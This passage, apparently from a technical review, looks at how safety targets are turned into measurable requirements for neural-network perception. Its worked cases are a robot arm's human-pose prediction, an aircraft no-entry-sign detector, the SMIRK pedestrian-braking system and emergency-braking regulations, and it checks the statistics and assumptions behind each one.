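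Thumm and colleagues tested this idea on predicted movements of only 0.4 seconds. For each movement, they took the largest of the 130 scores (13 joints at ten time steps), then used these maximums to set one q for all the spheres. This accounts for the dependence between joints and time steps within a prediction, but successive predictions overlap, so the calibration cases are still not exchangeable.

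Conditions can also change after calibration. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals*, point out that a robot's data arrive in sequence and depend on its own earlier actions. They use a method that adjusts the allowed miss rate after every prediction:

next rate = current rate + η × (α − e)

Here e is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and η sets the step size. If α is 10% and η is 0.01, a miss lowers the allowed rate by 0.9 percentage points, which widens the next sets, and each success raises it by 0.1 points. Over a long run the share of misses approaches α, even if conditions change. But the method adjusts only after a miss, so it protects people poorly when the first miss can break someone's arm.

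Thumm and colleagues instead try to recognise unfamiliar inputs, using two monitors that compare each image and each sequence of poses with the training data. If an image is too unusual, the program replaces the pose estimated from it with the one it had already predicted for that moment. Without this substitution, a single rejected image would block predictions until 50 new poses had arrived, so randomly rejecting 5% of images would make 92% of predictions fail. Reusing earlier predictions reduced interruptions by 24% but increased the average position error by 1.9%.

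The calibration does not cover these reused predictions. In the main test, the monitors also caught only 2 of the 436 predictions in which a joint left its sphere, because nearly all the inputs behind those errors looked familiar.

### From a missed joint to a collision

A joint outside its sphere does no harm if the robot is on the other side of the room. Thumm and colleagues therefore split the hourly failure rate into three factors:

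dangerous failures per hour = N × P(F) × P(D | F)

N is the number of safety checks in an hour, which is 900,000 with a check every 4 milliseconds. P(F) is the probability that at least one joint leaves its sphere during a prediction, and P(D | F) is the probability that the robot then hits the person after the safety program has approved the movement.

To estimate P(F), the researchers counted the failed predictions in the test recordings. Before calculating the exact binomial limit, they reduced the number of trials to allow for the overlap between predictions. They calculated how strongly a failure at one moment is correlated with a failure one step later, two steps later and so on, and added up these correlations ρ:

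L = 1 + 2 × (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …)

They then divided the number of predictions by 2L, with the extra factor of 2 because the data set contains each movement twice, with slightly shifted timing. If L were 25, for example, 10,000 predictions would count as 200 independent trials. They obtained an upper limit of 1.3% on P(F). This is far above 1.6 in 10,000 because a prediction fails if any one of its 130 joint positions is outside its sphere.

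At 900,000 checks an hour, a P(F) of 1.3% would mean 11,700 failed predictions an hour, so the system's safety depends on how often these lead to a collision. To estimate this, the researchers replayed the failed predictions in simulation, with the person at random positions and angles within 10 metres of the robot while it moved objects. The robot hit the person four times in 265 billion replays.

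For four collisions in 265 billion trials, the upper limit on P(D | F) is about 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ at 99.9995% confidence. The researchers used this confidence level for both limits so that they hold together with 99.999% confidence. The result is:

900,000 × 0.013 × 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁻⁷

This is just below one dangerous failure in a million hours. The researchers repeated the test with other ways of setting the spheres.

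| How the spheres are set | Joint positions missed, per 10,000 | Median volume | Simulated collisions | Upper limit on failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, not calibrated | 68 | 0.011 m³ | 24,722 | 1.6 × 10⁻² |
| Calibrated for each joint and time step | 1.6 | 0.090 m³ | 4 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Calibrated for the whole movement | 0.01 | 0.413 m³ | 0 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Speed of 2 m/s (ISO 13855) | 0.05 | 0.686 m³ | 0 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |

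The uncalibrated version could fail as often as once in about 60 hours. The main version meets the limit with sets typically 7.6 times smaller than the ISO 13855 model's. Calibrating for the whole movement looks more attractive for safety, since its failure limit is about 50 times lower and its median volume is still smaller than the ISO model's. Its drawback is that one set in twenty is bigger than 6.4 cubic metres, about twice the corresponding figure for the ISO model, and would probably stop the robot.

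The main version has a small margin. A fifth collision in the simulation would have raised its upper limit to about 1.03 × 10⁻⁶, above the maximum for level d. The researchers could have widened the margin by running more simulated trials, because the best estimate from four collisions is much lower than the upper limit. But more trials would not add new kinds of failure, because the 265 billion trials replay fewer than 440 failed predictions, all from the same person, about 600 million times each. The 99.999% confidence accounts for chance in the random placements and, roughly, for the limited length of the recordings, but not for the possibility that other people move differently.

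The figure also depends on the test setup. The researchers removed all movements faster than 2 metres a second because the ISO model assumes there are none, so the main version was not tested on them either. In the simulation, the person was in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes of each hour. Someone who spent 23 minutes there would face roughly ten times the risk, and the limit for level d would no longer be met. Random placement also assumes that predictions fail equally often at any distance from the robot. In a workshop, they may fail more often close to it, where the arm can hide a hand from the camera and people may flinch.

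The researchers also ran the system on a real robot arm, which always stopped before the operator could reach it. No practical number of such trials could confirm a rate of one failure in a million hours. The system took a median of 66 milliseconds to process an image, while a new image arrived every 40 milliseconds. The researchers leave a guarantee on timing to future work.

Thumm and colleagues say their failure rate is necessary but not sufficient for level d. ISO 13849-1 also has requirements for detecting faults, software errors, and single causes that disable several parts at once. Their system has one chain of camera, computer and software, with no second channel to stop the robot if the first fails.

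## Aircraft sign detection: a minimum recall from a safety target

Thumm and colleagues started with two trained networks and worked out how often the robot might hit someone. Aircraft engineers usually work in the opposite direction. They decide how often a failure may occur, divide that allowance among the parts of the system, and require each part to stay within its share. If a part is a neural network, someone must turn its share into a number that developers can measure on test images, such as recall.

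*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives a minimum recall from a safety target for a system that warns pilots when they are taxiing towards a no-entry sign. These signs keep aircraft from entering one-way taxiways in the wrong direction or roads that cross the airfield. A camera films the view ahead, a neural network looks for the sign in each image, and a simple rule alerts the crew if the network finds it in enough of the images. The system can also apply the brakes, but Pai's derivation covers only the warning.

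### From a severity class to a share of the risk

Aviation authorities classify failures by the worst effect they could credibly have, and set a maximum acceptable probability for each class. Pilots are still expected to see the sign themselves and slow down, so a missing alert removes only an extra layer of protection. The analysis therefore classifies it as a minor failure, a category that covers slight reductions in safety margins and slight increases in the crew's workload. The target probability for minor failures is at most 1 in 1,000 per flight hour.

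This lenient target assumes that pilots watch for signs as carefully with the system as without it. The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA (2026), notes that people may trust the outputs of AI systems too much. If crews began to rely on the alert, a missing one would no longer be a minor failure. Fog or low sun could also hide a sign from the pilot and the camera at the same time.

Engineers divide the target with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes. The probabilities of rare causes roughly add up if any one of them is enough to produce the failure, and the probabilities of independent causes multiply if all of them must occur together. The failure at the top of Pai's tree is a malfunction of the alert, which can come from the flight warning system, random hardware faults, or the braking controller, which may have received a wrong output from the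 sign detector.

Pai takes the numbers from an earlier analysis of the same system by Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024), *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*. For an average flight of four hours, that analysis allows 4 failures in 1,000 flights overall. It allots a tenth of this to the sign detector, or 4 failures in 10,000 flights. It also assumes two no-entry signs per flight, which leaves 2 in 10,000 for each sign. Pai calls this the target per taxi operation, which makes sense if the aircraft meets one sign on the way to the runway and another on the way to the gate.

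Assigning a failure probability to software is unusual. A program does the same thing whenever it receives the same input, so aviation standards treat its errors as design mistakes and require more rigorous development where the consequences are worse. A trained network that has stopped learning is just as predictable, so if it misses the sign in one image, it will miss it every time it receives exactly that image.

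Pai's justification is that the images themselves arrive with certain frequencies, and so the wrong answers do too:

P(failure) = the sum of P(x) over all inputs x that the network gets wrong

Defined this way, the probability depends on the airports and the weather as well as the neural network. It can rise when an airline adds a foggy destination, even if the software stays the same.

### Six detections out of twelve

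At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second, an aircraft covers 46 metres during the 3 seconds that the analysis allows for the pilot to react. It needs another 20 metres to stop at the maximum deceleration of 6 m/s². The system has to detect a sign from at most 85 metres away, which leaves about 19 metres for detection. The aircraft covers that distance in 1.2 seconds, which is enough time for the 12 images the system uses at about ten images a second.

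The crew gets an alert if the network finds the sign in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. The system therefore fails when the network misses the sign in 7 or more. Let p be the miss rate per image. If the images are independent, the number of misses follows the binomial distribution:

P(no alert) = Σ (from i = 7 to 12) C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

For a miss rate of 0.1, the first term is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, and the other five terms bring the total to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵. This is 5 failures in 100,000, a quarter of the target limit of 2 in 10,000. A miss rate of 0.124 gives almost exactly that limit.

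Pai therefore requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 on the test set, which means a recall of at least 90% per image. The true miss rate may be as high as 0.124. The test limit is lower because the network may perform better on the test set than it really does overall.

The minimum recall depends heavily on the voting rule. Pai considers rules that require five, six or seven detections out of 12. The same formula also gives the minimum recall for the two extremes, which require one detection or all 12.

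| Detections needed for an alert | Highest miss rate per image | Lowest recall per image |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 12 | 0.0017% | 99.998% |
| 7 of 12 | 8.3% | 91.7% |
| 6 of 12 | 12.4% | 87.6% |
| 5 of 12 | 17.3% | 82.7% |
| 1 of 12 | 49.2% | 50.8% |

Pai gives a range of miss rates for the three middle rules, from 8.7% to 17.7%. The range was apparently read off a graph, and both ends are slightly too high. When seven detections are required, a miss rate of 8.7% leads to about 2.5 failures in 10,000, which is above the target. This error doesn't affect the final requirement, which uses the rule with six detections.

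Dmitriev and colleagues chose five detections and a miss rate of up to 19%. According to Pai, they used the Poisson distribution, though they acknowledged that the binomial is more precise. The Poisson distribution approximates the binomial when events are rare, but misses are not rare at 19%. The binomial formula gives about 4 failures in 10,000 for this combination, twice the target.

Another of Pai's requirements, which is harder to make sense of, limits the share of missed images in a set of 12 to 18.7%, the expected share plus one standard deviation. Three misses (25%) exceed this limit, although it takes seven to prevent an alert. A network that just meets the recall requirement, with a miss rate of 10%, would exceed the limit in about 11% of sets, even if the images were independent. The limit might still be useful as an early warning.

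### If all twelve images share one fate

The 12 images are taken within little more than a second and show the same sign from nearly the same angle. If the sign is faded, half covered by snow or lit from behind, that will be true in all of them. In the extreme case, the network detects the sign in every image or in none. A miss rate of 0.1 per image then gives a failure probability of 0.1, which is 500 times the target.

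Much weaker dependence is enough to push the failure probability above the target. Suppose one sign in a hundred is in such poor condition that the network misses it in 90% of images, while its miss rate on the others is 9.2%. The average miss rate is still 10%, and the correlation between two images of the same sign is only about 0.07. But the system fails on almost all the bad signs, so its failure probability is about 1%, or 50 times the target.

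The traffic sign experiment at Fraunhofer IESE gives some idea of how strongly a network's errors on images in the same series can depend on each other. If the errors had been independent, a majority vote over ten images would have been wrong in about 0.03% of cases, but the measured rate was more than a hundred times higher. Some of this dependence came from the simulated defects, which affected whole series of images, though real rain and dirt also last longer than a second.

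If the engineers assume nothing about how the errors are related, the minimum recall is about 99.99%. A failure takes at least 7 misses, and there are 12 × p misses per sign on average, so the failure probability cannot exceed 12 × p / 7. It reaches that limit when misses always come in groups of seven. Keeping the limit below 2 in 10,000 requires a miss rate p below about 0.00012. The minimum recall for the same target and voting rule therefore ranges from 87.6% to 99.99%, depending on what the engineers assume about the errors.

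The independence assumption also makes strict targets look easy to meet. If the target were 100 times stricter, at 2 failures in a million, the binomial formula would raise the minimum recall only to about 94%. But two unrecognisable signs in a million would be enough to reach that failure limit, and they would lower recall by only 0.0002 percentage points, too little for any test of recall on individual images to detect.

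### Setting a requirement and checking it

Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent, but replies that the formula is only for setting the requirements. Engineers must verify the finished system against every requirement, using realistic sequences of dependent images. The first requirement is the target itself, that fewer than 2 in 10,000 signs go unconfirmed.

This is a good answer for aircraft safety, because a network that misses whole signs might pass the recall test but would fail the test on complete sequences. It also means that the evidence for safety has to come from the sequences. Once engineers have that evidence, a recall of 90% adds little to it.

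Pai also makes the stronger claim that the requirements meet the target "by construction". The argument is that random errors lie between perfect behaviour and consistent failure, so requirements based on random errors describe the worst tolerable behaviour. But this doesn't follow for recall, because a detector with 90% recall can still fail consistently on some signs, which is worse than failing randomly.

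A recall of 90% is also not strictly necessary. A network could miss every sign in the first four images, when the sign is still small, and then detect it in the remaining eight. It would always alert the pilot, even though its recall would be only 67%.

So the 90% is best understood as a design goal. Developers need a target before they have a network whose errors they can study, and others can check and redo the calculation behind this one. With recordings of real approaches, developers could count how often misses cluster on the same sign and replace the binomial formula with one that fits those counts.

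The derivation also leaves out other sources of failure. Pai assumes that the camera works, that the images reach the network undamaged, and that nothing in view could be mistaken for a no-entry sign. The requirements don't yet cover robustness, meaning how the network behaves on disturbed or abnormal images. Pai suggests dividing the 12.4% in future between failures on these images and failures on ordinary new images, which would allow fewer of each.

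### No limit on false alarms

Pai's derivation sets no limit on the false alarm rate and no minimum precision, because Pai analyses only situations in which a sign is present, where a false alarm is impossible by definition. A network that answered "no-entry sign" for every image would have a recall of 100% and satisfy all ten of Pai's requirements, but it would warn the crew all the time.

Without a figure for false alarms, the derivation cannot show whether requiring six detections is better than requiring five or seven. If missed signs were the only concern, the best rule would be to alert the crew after a single detection, since a recall of 51% would then be enough. Requiring six helps prevent false alarms, because one image can easily contain something that looks like a sign.

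The fault tree includes false alarms as one of the two ways the sign detector can malfunction. The target of 2 in 10,000 covers both, but the calculation allots all of it to missed signs. Allotting half to false alarms would lower the highest acceptable miss rate under the six-detection rule from 12.4% to about 11.1%. The required recall of 90% would still satisfy the formula, but with a smaller margin. Pai lists false alarms as future work and concedes that the present requirements are too optimistic without them.

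*Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications*, an earlier case study of airport sign recognition from the Technical University of Munich, does set a minimum precision. At least 95% of the signs the system reports must be correct, including their content.

### How many signs to test

To show that a network meets the recall requirement, engineers need enough test images to rule out a lucky result. Pai calculates the number with Hoeffding's inequality. It limits the probability δ that an error rate measured on n independent images differs from the true rate by more than ε:

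n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2 × ε²)

Pai chooses a δ of 0.001. The tolerance ε is 0.012, half the gap between the required miss rate of 0.1 and the highest acceptable miss rate of 0.124. These values require 26,393 images. If the network misses the sign in no more than 10% of them, its true miss rate is very probably below 11.2%.

The number is so high partly because Hoeffding's inequality does not take into account that misses are fairly uncommon. Pai notes that other methods may need fewer samples. With the normal approximation to the binomial, about 6,800 images would give the same tolerance at the same confidence. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of images needed. Using the full gap of 0.024 as the tolerance, instead of half of it, would reduce Hoeffding's figure to about 6,600.

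These have to be independent images, so on the most cautious view engineers would need one image from each of 26,393 separate encounters.

With that many encounters, they could almost test the target directly. By the rule of three, about 15,000 encounters without a missed alert would show, at 95% confidence, that the system fails on fewer than 2 signs in 10,000. The 99.9% confidence that Pai uses would require about 34,500. Because the direct test counts each encounter as one trial, dependence between images from the same encounter doesn't affect the result.

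At two signs per flight, 15,000 encounters would take 7,500 flights. Twenty aircraft making two flights a day each would complete them in a little over six months, with the system recording in the background but not yet alerting anyone. This is much more practical than the three million hours that a direct test of the robot arm would have required, because the severity class here is minor. A target 100 times stricter would take 1.5 million encounters.

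Even 15,000 encounters could be weaker evidence than they seem, because airlines fly the same routes repeatedly. Twenty aircraft based at one airport would pass the same few signs thousands of times, and the results would tell us little about how well the system detects a faded sign at an airport the fleet has never visited. A single missed alert would also increase the number of encounters needed at 95% confidence to about 23,700.

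### Estimating reliability from expected use

Pai contrasts this top-down derivation with bottom-up approaches, which start from the trained network and estimate how reliable it will be, and gives two examples. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) builds on the operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input will occur in use. *Quantifying Lower Reliability Bounds of Deep Neural Networks* (Scheerer, Take and Klamroth, 2024) derives a lower limit on a network's reliability from conformal prediction, the method that set the size of the spheres around people in the robot study.

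An operational profile for the sign detector might look like this. Suppose 90% of encounters take place in clear weather, where the system misses 1 sign in 100,000. Another 9% take place in rain, where it misses 1 in 10,000, and 1% in fog, where it misses 1 in 100. The overall failure probability is:

0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.09 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00012

This is within the target of 2 in 10,000, though about 85% of the failures happen in fog. On routes where fog accounts for 3% of encounters instead of 1%, and clear weather for correspondingly fewer, the same system would fail on 3.2 signs in 10,000 and miss the target.

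A profile also helps engineers decide where to collect data. A random sample of 15,000 encounters would include only about 150 in fog, and even if the system detected all 150 signs, its failure rate in fog could still be as high as 2%. The engineers could instead record several thousand approaches in fog and then weight the result by how common fog is. This works only if the weights are right and the profile includes the conditions that cause failures. For example, a profile that records the weather but not the condition of the signs would not distinguish faded signs from others.

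Developers can use Pai's derivation to set a target before they train a network. Once they have a trained network and data from it, they can make a bottom-up estimate and compare it with the target. For the sign detector, they would do best to estimate failures per encounter, because with a failure rate per image they would again have to account for how the 12 images are related.

### Guidance from regulators and standards bodies

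In its guidance, EASA already calls for a link between an AI system's performance metrics and its safety assessment. *AI Safety* (2025), a paper from the European Rotorcraft Forum, cites this passage and proposes such a link for classifiers with two possible answers. Pai finds that the March 2024 edition of the guidance does not explain how to derive valid performance requirements from a safety target, or which metrics and values to use.

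EASA says it published a proposed third edition in June 2026. It had first proposed actual rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as saying these rules would at first limit how critical an AI system's function may be, and would not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in use. A ban on continued learning fits Pai's derivation, which assumes that the network stays the same after training. Public comments on the proposed rules closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that the agency had not yet responded. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

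The industry's own standard for machine learning in aircraft is also unfinished. SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, are developing it together under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. Pai reports that parts of the derivation have informed their work. A committee presentation from August 2025, SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the publication date, but the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with a companion document on use cases to follow in June 2027.

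## Pedestrian braking: limits on misses and on false braking

A false warning about a no-entry sign distracts a flight crew, but a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a fatal crash. Developers of automatic emergency braking therefore need limits on both false braking and missed pedestrians.

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) set limits on both misses and false braking for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. They published its code, images and whole safety case (a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use), so outsiders can check the numbers.

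SMIRK operates in easy conditions, on a rural road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When the radar finds an object that the car would hit in less than 4 seconds (78 metres at 70 km/h), a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image. If it finds one, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data. If the detection passes that check and a few common-sense rules, the car brakes as hard as it can.

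### Two opposed hazards

Two road-vehicle standards apply to a pedestrian braking system. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448, known as SOTIF, covers hazards from a system that works as designed but not well enough, such as a network that fails to recognise a child. Engineers start by listing the hazards and rating how severe each one is and how well the driver could control it. Borg and colleagues identified two hazards for pedestrian braking.

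| Hazard | Severity | Driver's control |
|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | Very high, with a high risk of death | High, because the driver can still brake |
| Braking for nothing ("ghost braking") | High, and possibly fatal | Very low, because the driver has no chance to counteract it |

Missing a pedestrian is worse than a false alarm, but SMIRK only assists a driver who should be watching the road anyway, which is a reason to tolerate more misses than false alarms. This reasoning relies on the assumption, also made in the aircraft analysis, that people stay as attentive with the system as without it. In a driverless car, nobody could brake for a pedestrian the system missed, so the same ratings would require a much stricter limit on misses.

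Borg and colleagues turned the two hazards into these limits, among others:

- an accuracy of 93% for pedestrians within 80 metres
- a miss rate of at most 7% within 50 metres
- false positives in at most 0.1% of images within 80 metres
- at most one miss in five consecutive images, for 99% of such sequences, within 80 metres

The limit on false positives (0.1%) is 70 times lower than the limit on misses (7%). The ratings are consistent with a lower limit for false positives, but they are given in words, and the safety case contains no calculation that derives either percentage from them.

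It is also hard to tell how much ghost braking a limit of 0.1% false positives per image allows. The camera takes ten images a second, so the network could examine a harmless object up to 40 times in 4 seconds. Suppose one false positive is enough to apply the brakes. The car would then brake for nothing in about 4% of these encounters if the errors were independent, and in 0.1% if all 40 images always gave the same result. The number of ghost brakings per hour also depends on how often the radar reports a harmless object on a collision course, which the limit doesn't cover.

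### Where the numbers came from

The 93% comes from *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building a safety case in six stages, from the safety requirements to the use of the finished model. One of its example requirements is that a model should detect any person in a defined area "with an accuracy of at least 0.93".

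The example cites *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020), but that paper contains no such figure. AMLAS also states that its examples are only for clarification. The 93% apparently began as an illustration and became a requirement when Borg and colleagues reused it. They say that a 2019 paper by Henriksson and others inspired the limits of 7% and 0.1%.

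The rule about five images comes from Gauerhof and colleagues, who considered a self-driving car whose computer might be too slow to find every pedestrian in every image. An occasional miss does no harm in their car because the next component ignores changes that last for a single image. That reason doesn't apply to SMIRK, which acts on the latest image and whose published design doesn't include a component that smooths out single misses. Five images also cover more time in SMIRK. Gauerhof and colleagues' camera takes 30 images a second, so five images cover a sixth of a second. In SMIRK, they cover half a second, in which a car at 70 km/h travels almost 10 metres.

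Gauerhof and colleagues also give a reason for the distance of 50 metres, but their arithmetic looks wrong. They assume that comfortable braking slows a car by 20 km/h every second, and say that a car at 60 km/h needs around 50 metres to stop. At that rate, the car would stop in 3 seconds, averaging 30 km/h and covering 25 metres. A car that didn't slow down would cover 50 metres in that time. The mistake is on the safe side, since it leaves 25 metres for the system to react.

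Borrowed limits still give developers a target and let researchers compare systems that share one. Hawkins and colleagues accept existing systems, standards and expert opinion as sources for the acceptable level of risk. But a borrowed number is only as well founded as the original, and neither the AMLAS example nor the paper on crossings calculates how many people a car with 93% accuracy would hit. Gauerhof and colleagues also left the second hazard, unnecessary stopping, out of their analysis, so their requirements don't address it.

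Borg and colleagues say they validated the 93% for SMIRK, first in a feasibility study and later by testing the whole system. The system tests used a network that found more than 99% of pedestrians within 80 metres before the check for unfamiliar images, and about 98% after it. A good result with that network doesn't show that 93% would have been enough.

### Whether the limits agree

Let p be the miss rate per image. If misses were independent, the probability of at most one miss in five images would be:

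P(at most one miss) = (1 − p)⁵ + 5 × p × (1 − p)⁴

For a miss rate of 7%, this is about 96%. A network that only just met the limit on misses would therefore break the sequence rule, which requires 99%. Reaching 99% would require a miss rate of about 3.3% or lower.

The miss-rate limit covers pedestrians within 50 metres, while the stricter sequence rule extends to 80 metres, where people look smaller and are usually harder to detect. To meet both, a designer would have to aim for about 3.3% at all distances up to 80 metres, so the 7% limit would hardly matter.

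This changes if misses are not independent. A network that misses pedestrians in 7% of images, with the misses grouped in long runs, would fail about 7% of sequences. One that misses every fifth image would pass every sequence despite a miss rate of 20%. Neither rule can replace the other, so having both makes sense, but their limits should have been chosen together.

### What the tests found

The simulator had eight human figures. Borg and colleagues trained the network on three and used two for their own tests. Engineers who had not helped develop the network then tested it on the last three: a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker. This final test had 208,884 images, but they came from only 1,848 simulated walks by these three figures, plus some scenes with cubes and pyramids.

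| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With rejection of unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Miss rate within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Neither version meets all four limits. The network alone has too many false positives, and the version with rejection fails too many sequences. But Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets every requirement, because they test the 2.3% against a limit of 3%, although the written requirement of 99% allows only 1%.

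The "accuracy" here is the number of correct detections divided by the number of all images, including those without a pedestrian. Even a perfect detector would therefore have scored only 96.3% on these data, and it would have failed the requirement on a set where a tenth of the images had no pedestrian.

A false positive is not always a false alarm either. The network draws a box around each pedestrian, and the test counts the box as a false positive if it overlaps too little with the true outline. If the network draws a box badly around a distant child, braking would still be right.

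The 0.21% greatly understates how often the network raises a false alarm when no pedestrian is present, because 97% of the test images show a pedestrian. The published counts imply about 456 false positives in the 1,000 images outside the pedestrian scenes, which presumably show cubes and pyramids, so the network alone mistook a shape for a person in nearly half of them. With more of these images in the test set, the same network would have had a far higher rate of false positives per image.

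### The price of rejecting unfamiliar images

The second network is an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. It learned to do this on the training images, so a large difference between the original and the reconstruction suggests the image shows something new. The autoencoder rejected every cube and pyramid in the test, but it also rejected many people, and misses within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927.

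About 92% of the additional misses were images of the construction worker. Borg and colleagues don't report his miss rate within 50 metres, but if he appears in about a third of the near images, it was roughly 9%, above the 7% limit. None of the three figures in the training data was a road worker, so the autoencoder probably flagged his clothes as unfamiliar. The safety case examines children as the most troublesome group, but their miss rate within 50 metres was only 0.8%. The average over all three test figures was well below the limit, so it didn't reveal the problem with the construction worker.

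People partly out of view at the edge of the image were even harder to detect. The network alone missed them in 16% of these images, and rejection raised this to 22%. There were only 1,031 such images, but they show pedestrians entering or leaving the camera's view, and someone stepping into the road from the side is a typical case for emergency braking.

The misses also came in clusters. If they had been independent, the version with rejection would have failed in about 0.4% of sequences, but it failed in 2.3%. In use, SMIRK's design makes the clustering worse, because once it rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it whatever later images show. This is sensible for a traffic cone, but if SMIRK wrongly rejects a road worker once, the mistake lasts for the whole encounter.

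Over all distances, the rejection removed 457 false positives and added 2,762 misses, or about six misses for each false positive removed. But nearly all the images showed people. With equal numbers of images of people and of shapes, it would have removed more than 30 false positives for each miss it added. Whether the rejection was worthwhile depends on what the radar usually finds on a rural road, and a simulator with five simple shapes can't show that. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that their images without pedestrians have very little variety.

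### Braking in the simulator

The researchers also tested the complete system. They defined 2,430 combinations of starting point, distance, speed, direction and type of pedestrian, and chose 25 that together include every pair of values. SMIRK braked at the first possible moment in all 25 and avoided 23 collisions. Better detection would not have helped in one of the other two, because the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres a second, which had hardly slowed down when it hit her.

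In another 13 scenarios, a shape crossed the car's path and SMIRK never braked for it. The researchers repeated all the scenarios with slightly changed values and got the same result. Even if the 26 runs with shapes were independent, the rate of ghost braking in such encounters could be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence.

Real streets are also much harder than this simulator. Gauerhof and colleagues tested a different network on videos of real crossings. Its average miss rate was 29% for pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall, and 47% for unobstructed pedestrians between 50 and 75 pixels. These figures are averages over several false-positive rates, so they are not directly comparable with SMIRK's, but the gap is very large. Gauerhof and colleagues could not test their rule about five images because they lacked the software.

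### Near and distant pedestrians

A miss rate gives the same weight to missing a pedestrian 12 metres ahead as to missing one 49 metres ahead, although the nearer miss is more dangerous. Hawkins and colleagues make the same point about road signs, where misreading a 40 mph limit as 30 is much less dangerous than misreading it as 70.

Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, propose giving each object a weight that depends on its distance, its direction of movement and its speed relative to the car. Recall then becomes:

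weighted recall = total weight of the detected objects / total weight of all objects

Suppose there are two pedestrians close to the car, each with a weight of 1, and eight far away, each with a weight of 0.1. A detector that misses one of the ten has a recall of 90%, but its weighted recall is 96% if the missed pedestrian is far away and 64% if the pedestrian is close. Precision can be weighted in a similar way. When Ceccarelli and Montecchi compared nine detectors on a public set of driving data, they found that in several settings the detectors with the best ordinary scores did not have the best weighted scores.

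In SMIRK, all the misses that the autoencoder added were within 50 metres. Recall fell from 99.9% to 98.0% within 80 metres, and from 99.8% to 96.6% within 50 metres. Giving closer pedestrians more weight would have made the drop in recall more visible.

The weights are a matter of judgement, though, and a weighted recall of 96% is no longer the share of anything an engineer can count, so it can't be used to calculate collisions per hour. Weighted measures are most useful for choosing between detectors. A requirement is probably clearer if it sets a separate limit for each range of distances or times to collision, since 50 metres leaves 2.6 seconds at 70 km/h but 6 seconds at 30 km/h.

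### If a person can see it

A requirement can also use human eyesight as the standard. Boyue Caroline Hu, Lina Marsso and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, propose that if a change to an image doesn't affect people's decisions, it shouldn't affect the model's either.

To apply this, researchers alter images by increasing amounts, for example by blurring them, and ask people what they see. The range people tolerate ends where they start to make more mistakes. Within that range, the model must either be at least as accurate as it was on the original images or keep giving the same answers. Hu, Marsso and colleagues collected answers from about 2,000 people for eight kinds of change and tested 13 image classifiers. They found weaknesses that other methods had not detected.

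The limit is attractive because it comes from measurements of people rather than from an example in a guidance document. It would suit a real car better than it would suit SMIRK, whose operating conditions exclude bad weather and dirt on the camera. But the requirement covers only the effect of the change. A detector that finds 60% of pedestrians in both clear and blurred images satisfies the first condition, and one that consistently overlooks road workers satisfies the second. Developers would still need a minimum recall for the original images.

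### False braking in official tests

In 2024, NHTSA, the US road safety agency, issued FMVSS No. 127, a standard for automatic emergency braking that includes two tests for false activation. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover trenches in the road. In the other, it drives between two parked cars. The system fails if it adds 0.25 g or more of braking to whatever the driver applies, where 1 g is the acceleration of a freely falling object.

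The European rules rely more on assessing the design. UN Regulation No. 152 requires manufacturers to design systems that avoid emergency braking when no collision is imminent, and to show the approval authority that they do, including in certain scenarios that might provoke a false reaction.

Neither regulation sets a maximum rate of false braking per hour or per kilometre. The tests can expose a system that reacts to common harmless objects, but they give little evidence of how often it will brake falsely. A system that braked falsely in one out of five such situations would still pass two single runs 64% of the time. By the rule of three, showing that false braking occurs less than once in 100,000 kilometres would take 300,000 kilometres without any false braking. Manufacturers could cover that distance on ordinary drives, with the system only recording in the background, as in the aircraft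 example.

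## Diabetic eye disease: bounds agreed with a regulator

IDx-DR is a program that looks for diabetic eye disease. Its developers discussed target values for recall and specificity with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in advance. A specificity target limits the rate of false alarms, whereas the official braking tests set no maximum rate of false braking. In April 2018, IDx-DR became the first AI system that the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a doctor checking the result.

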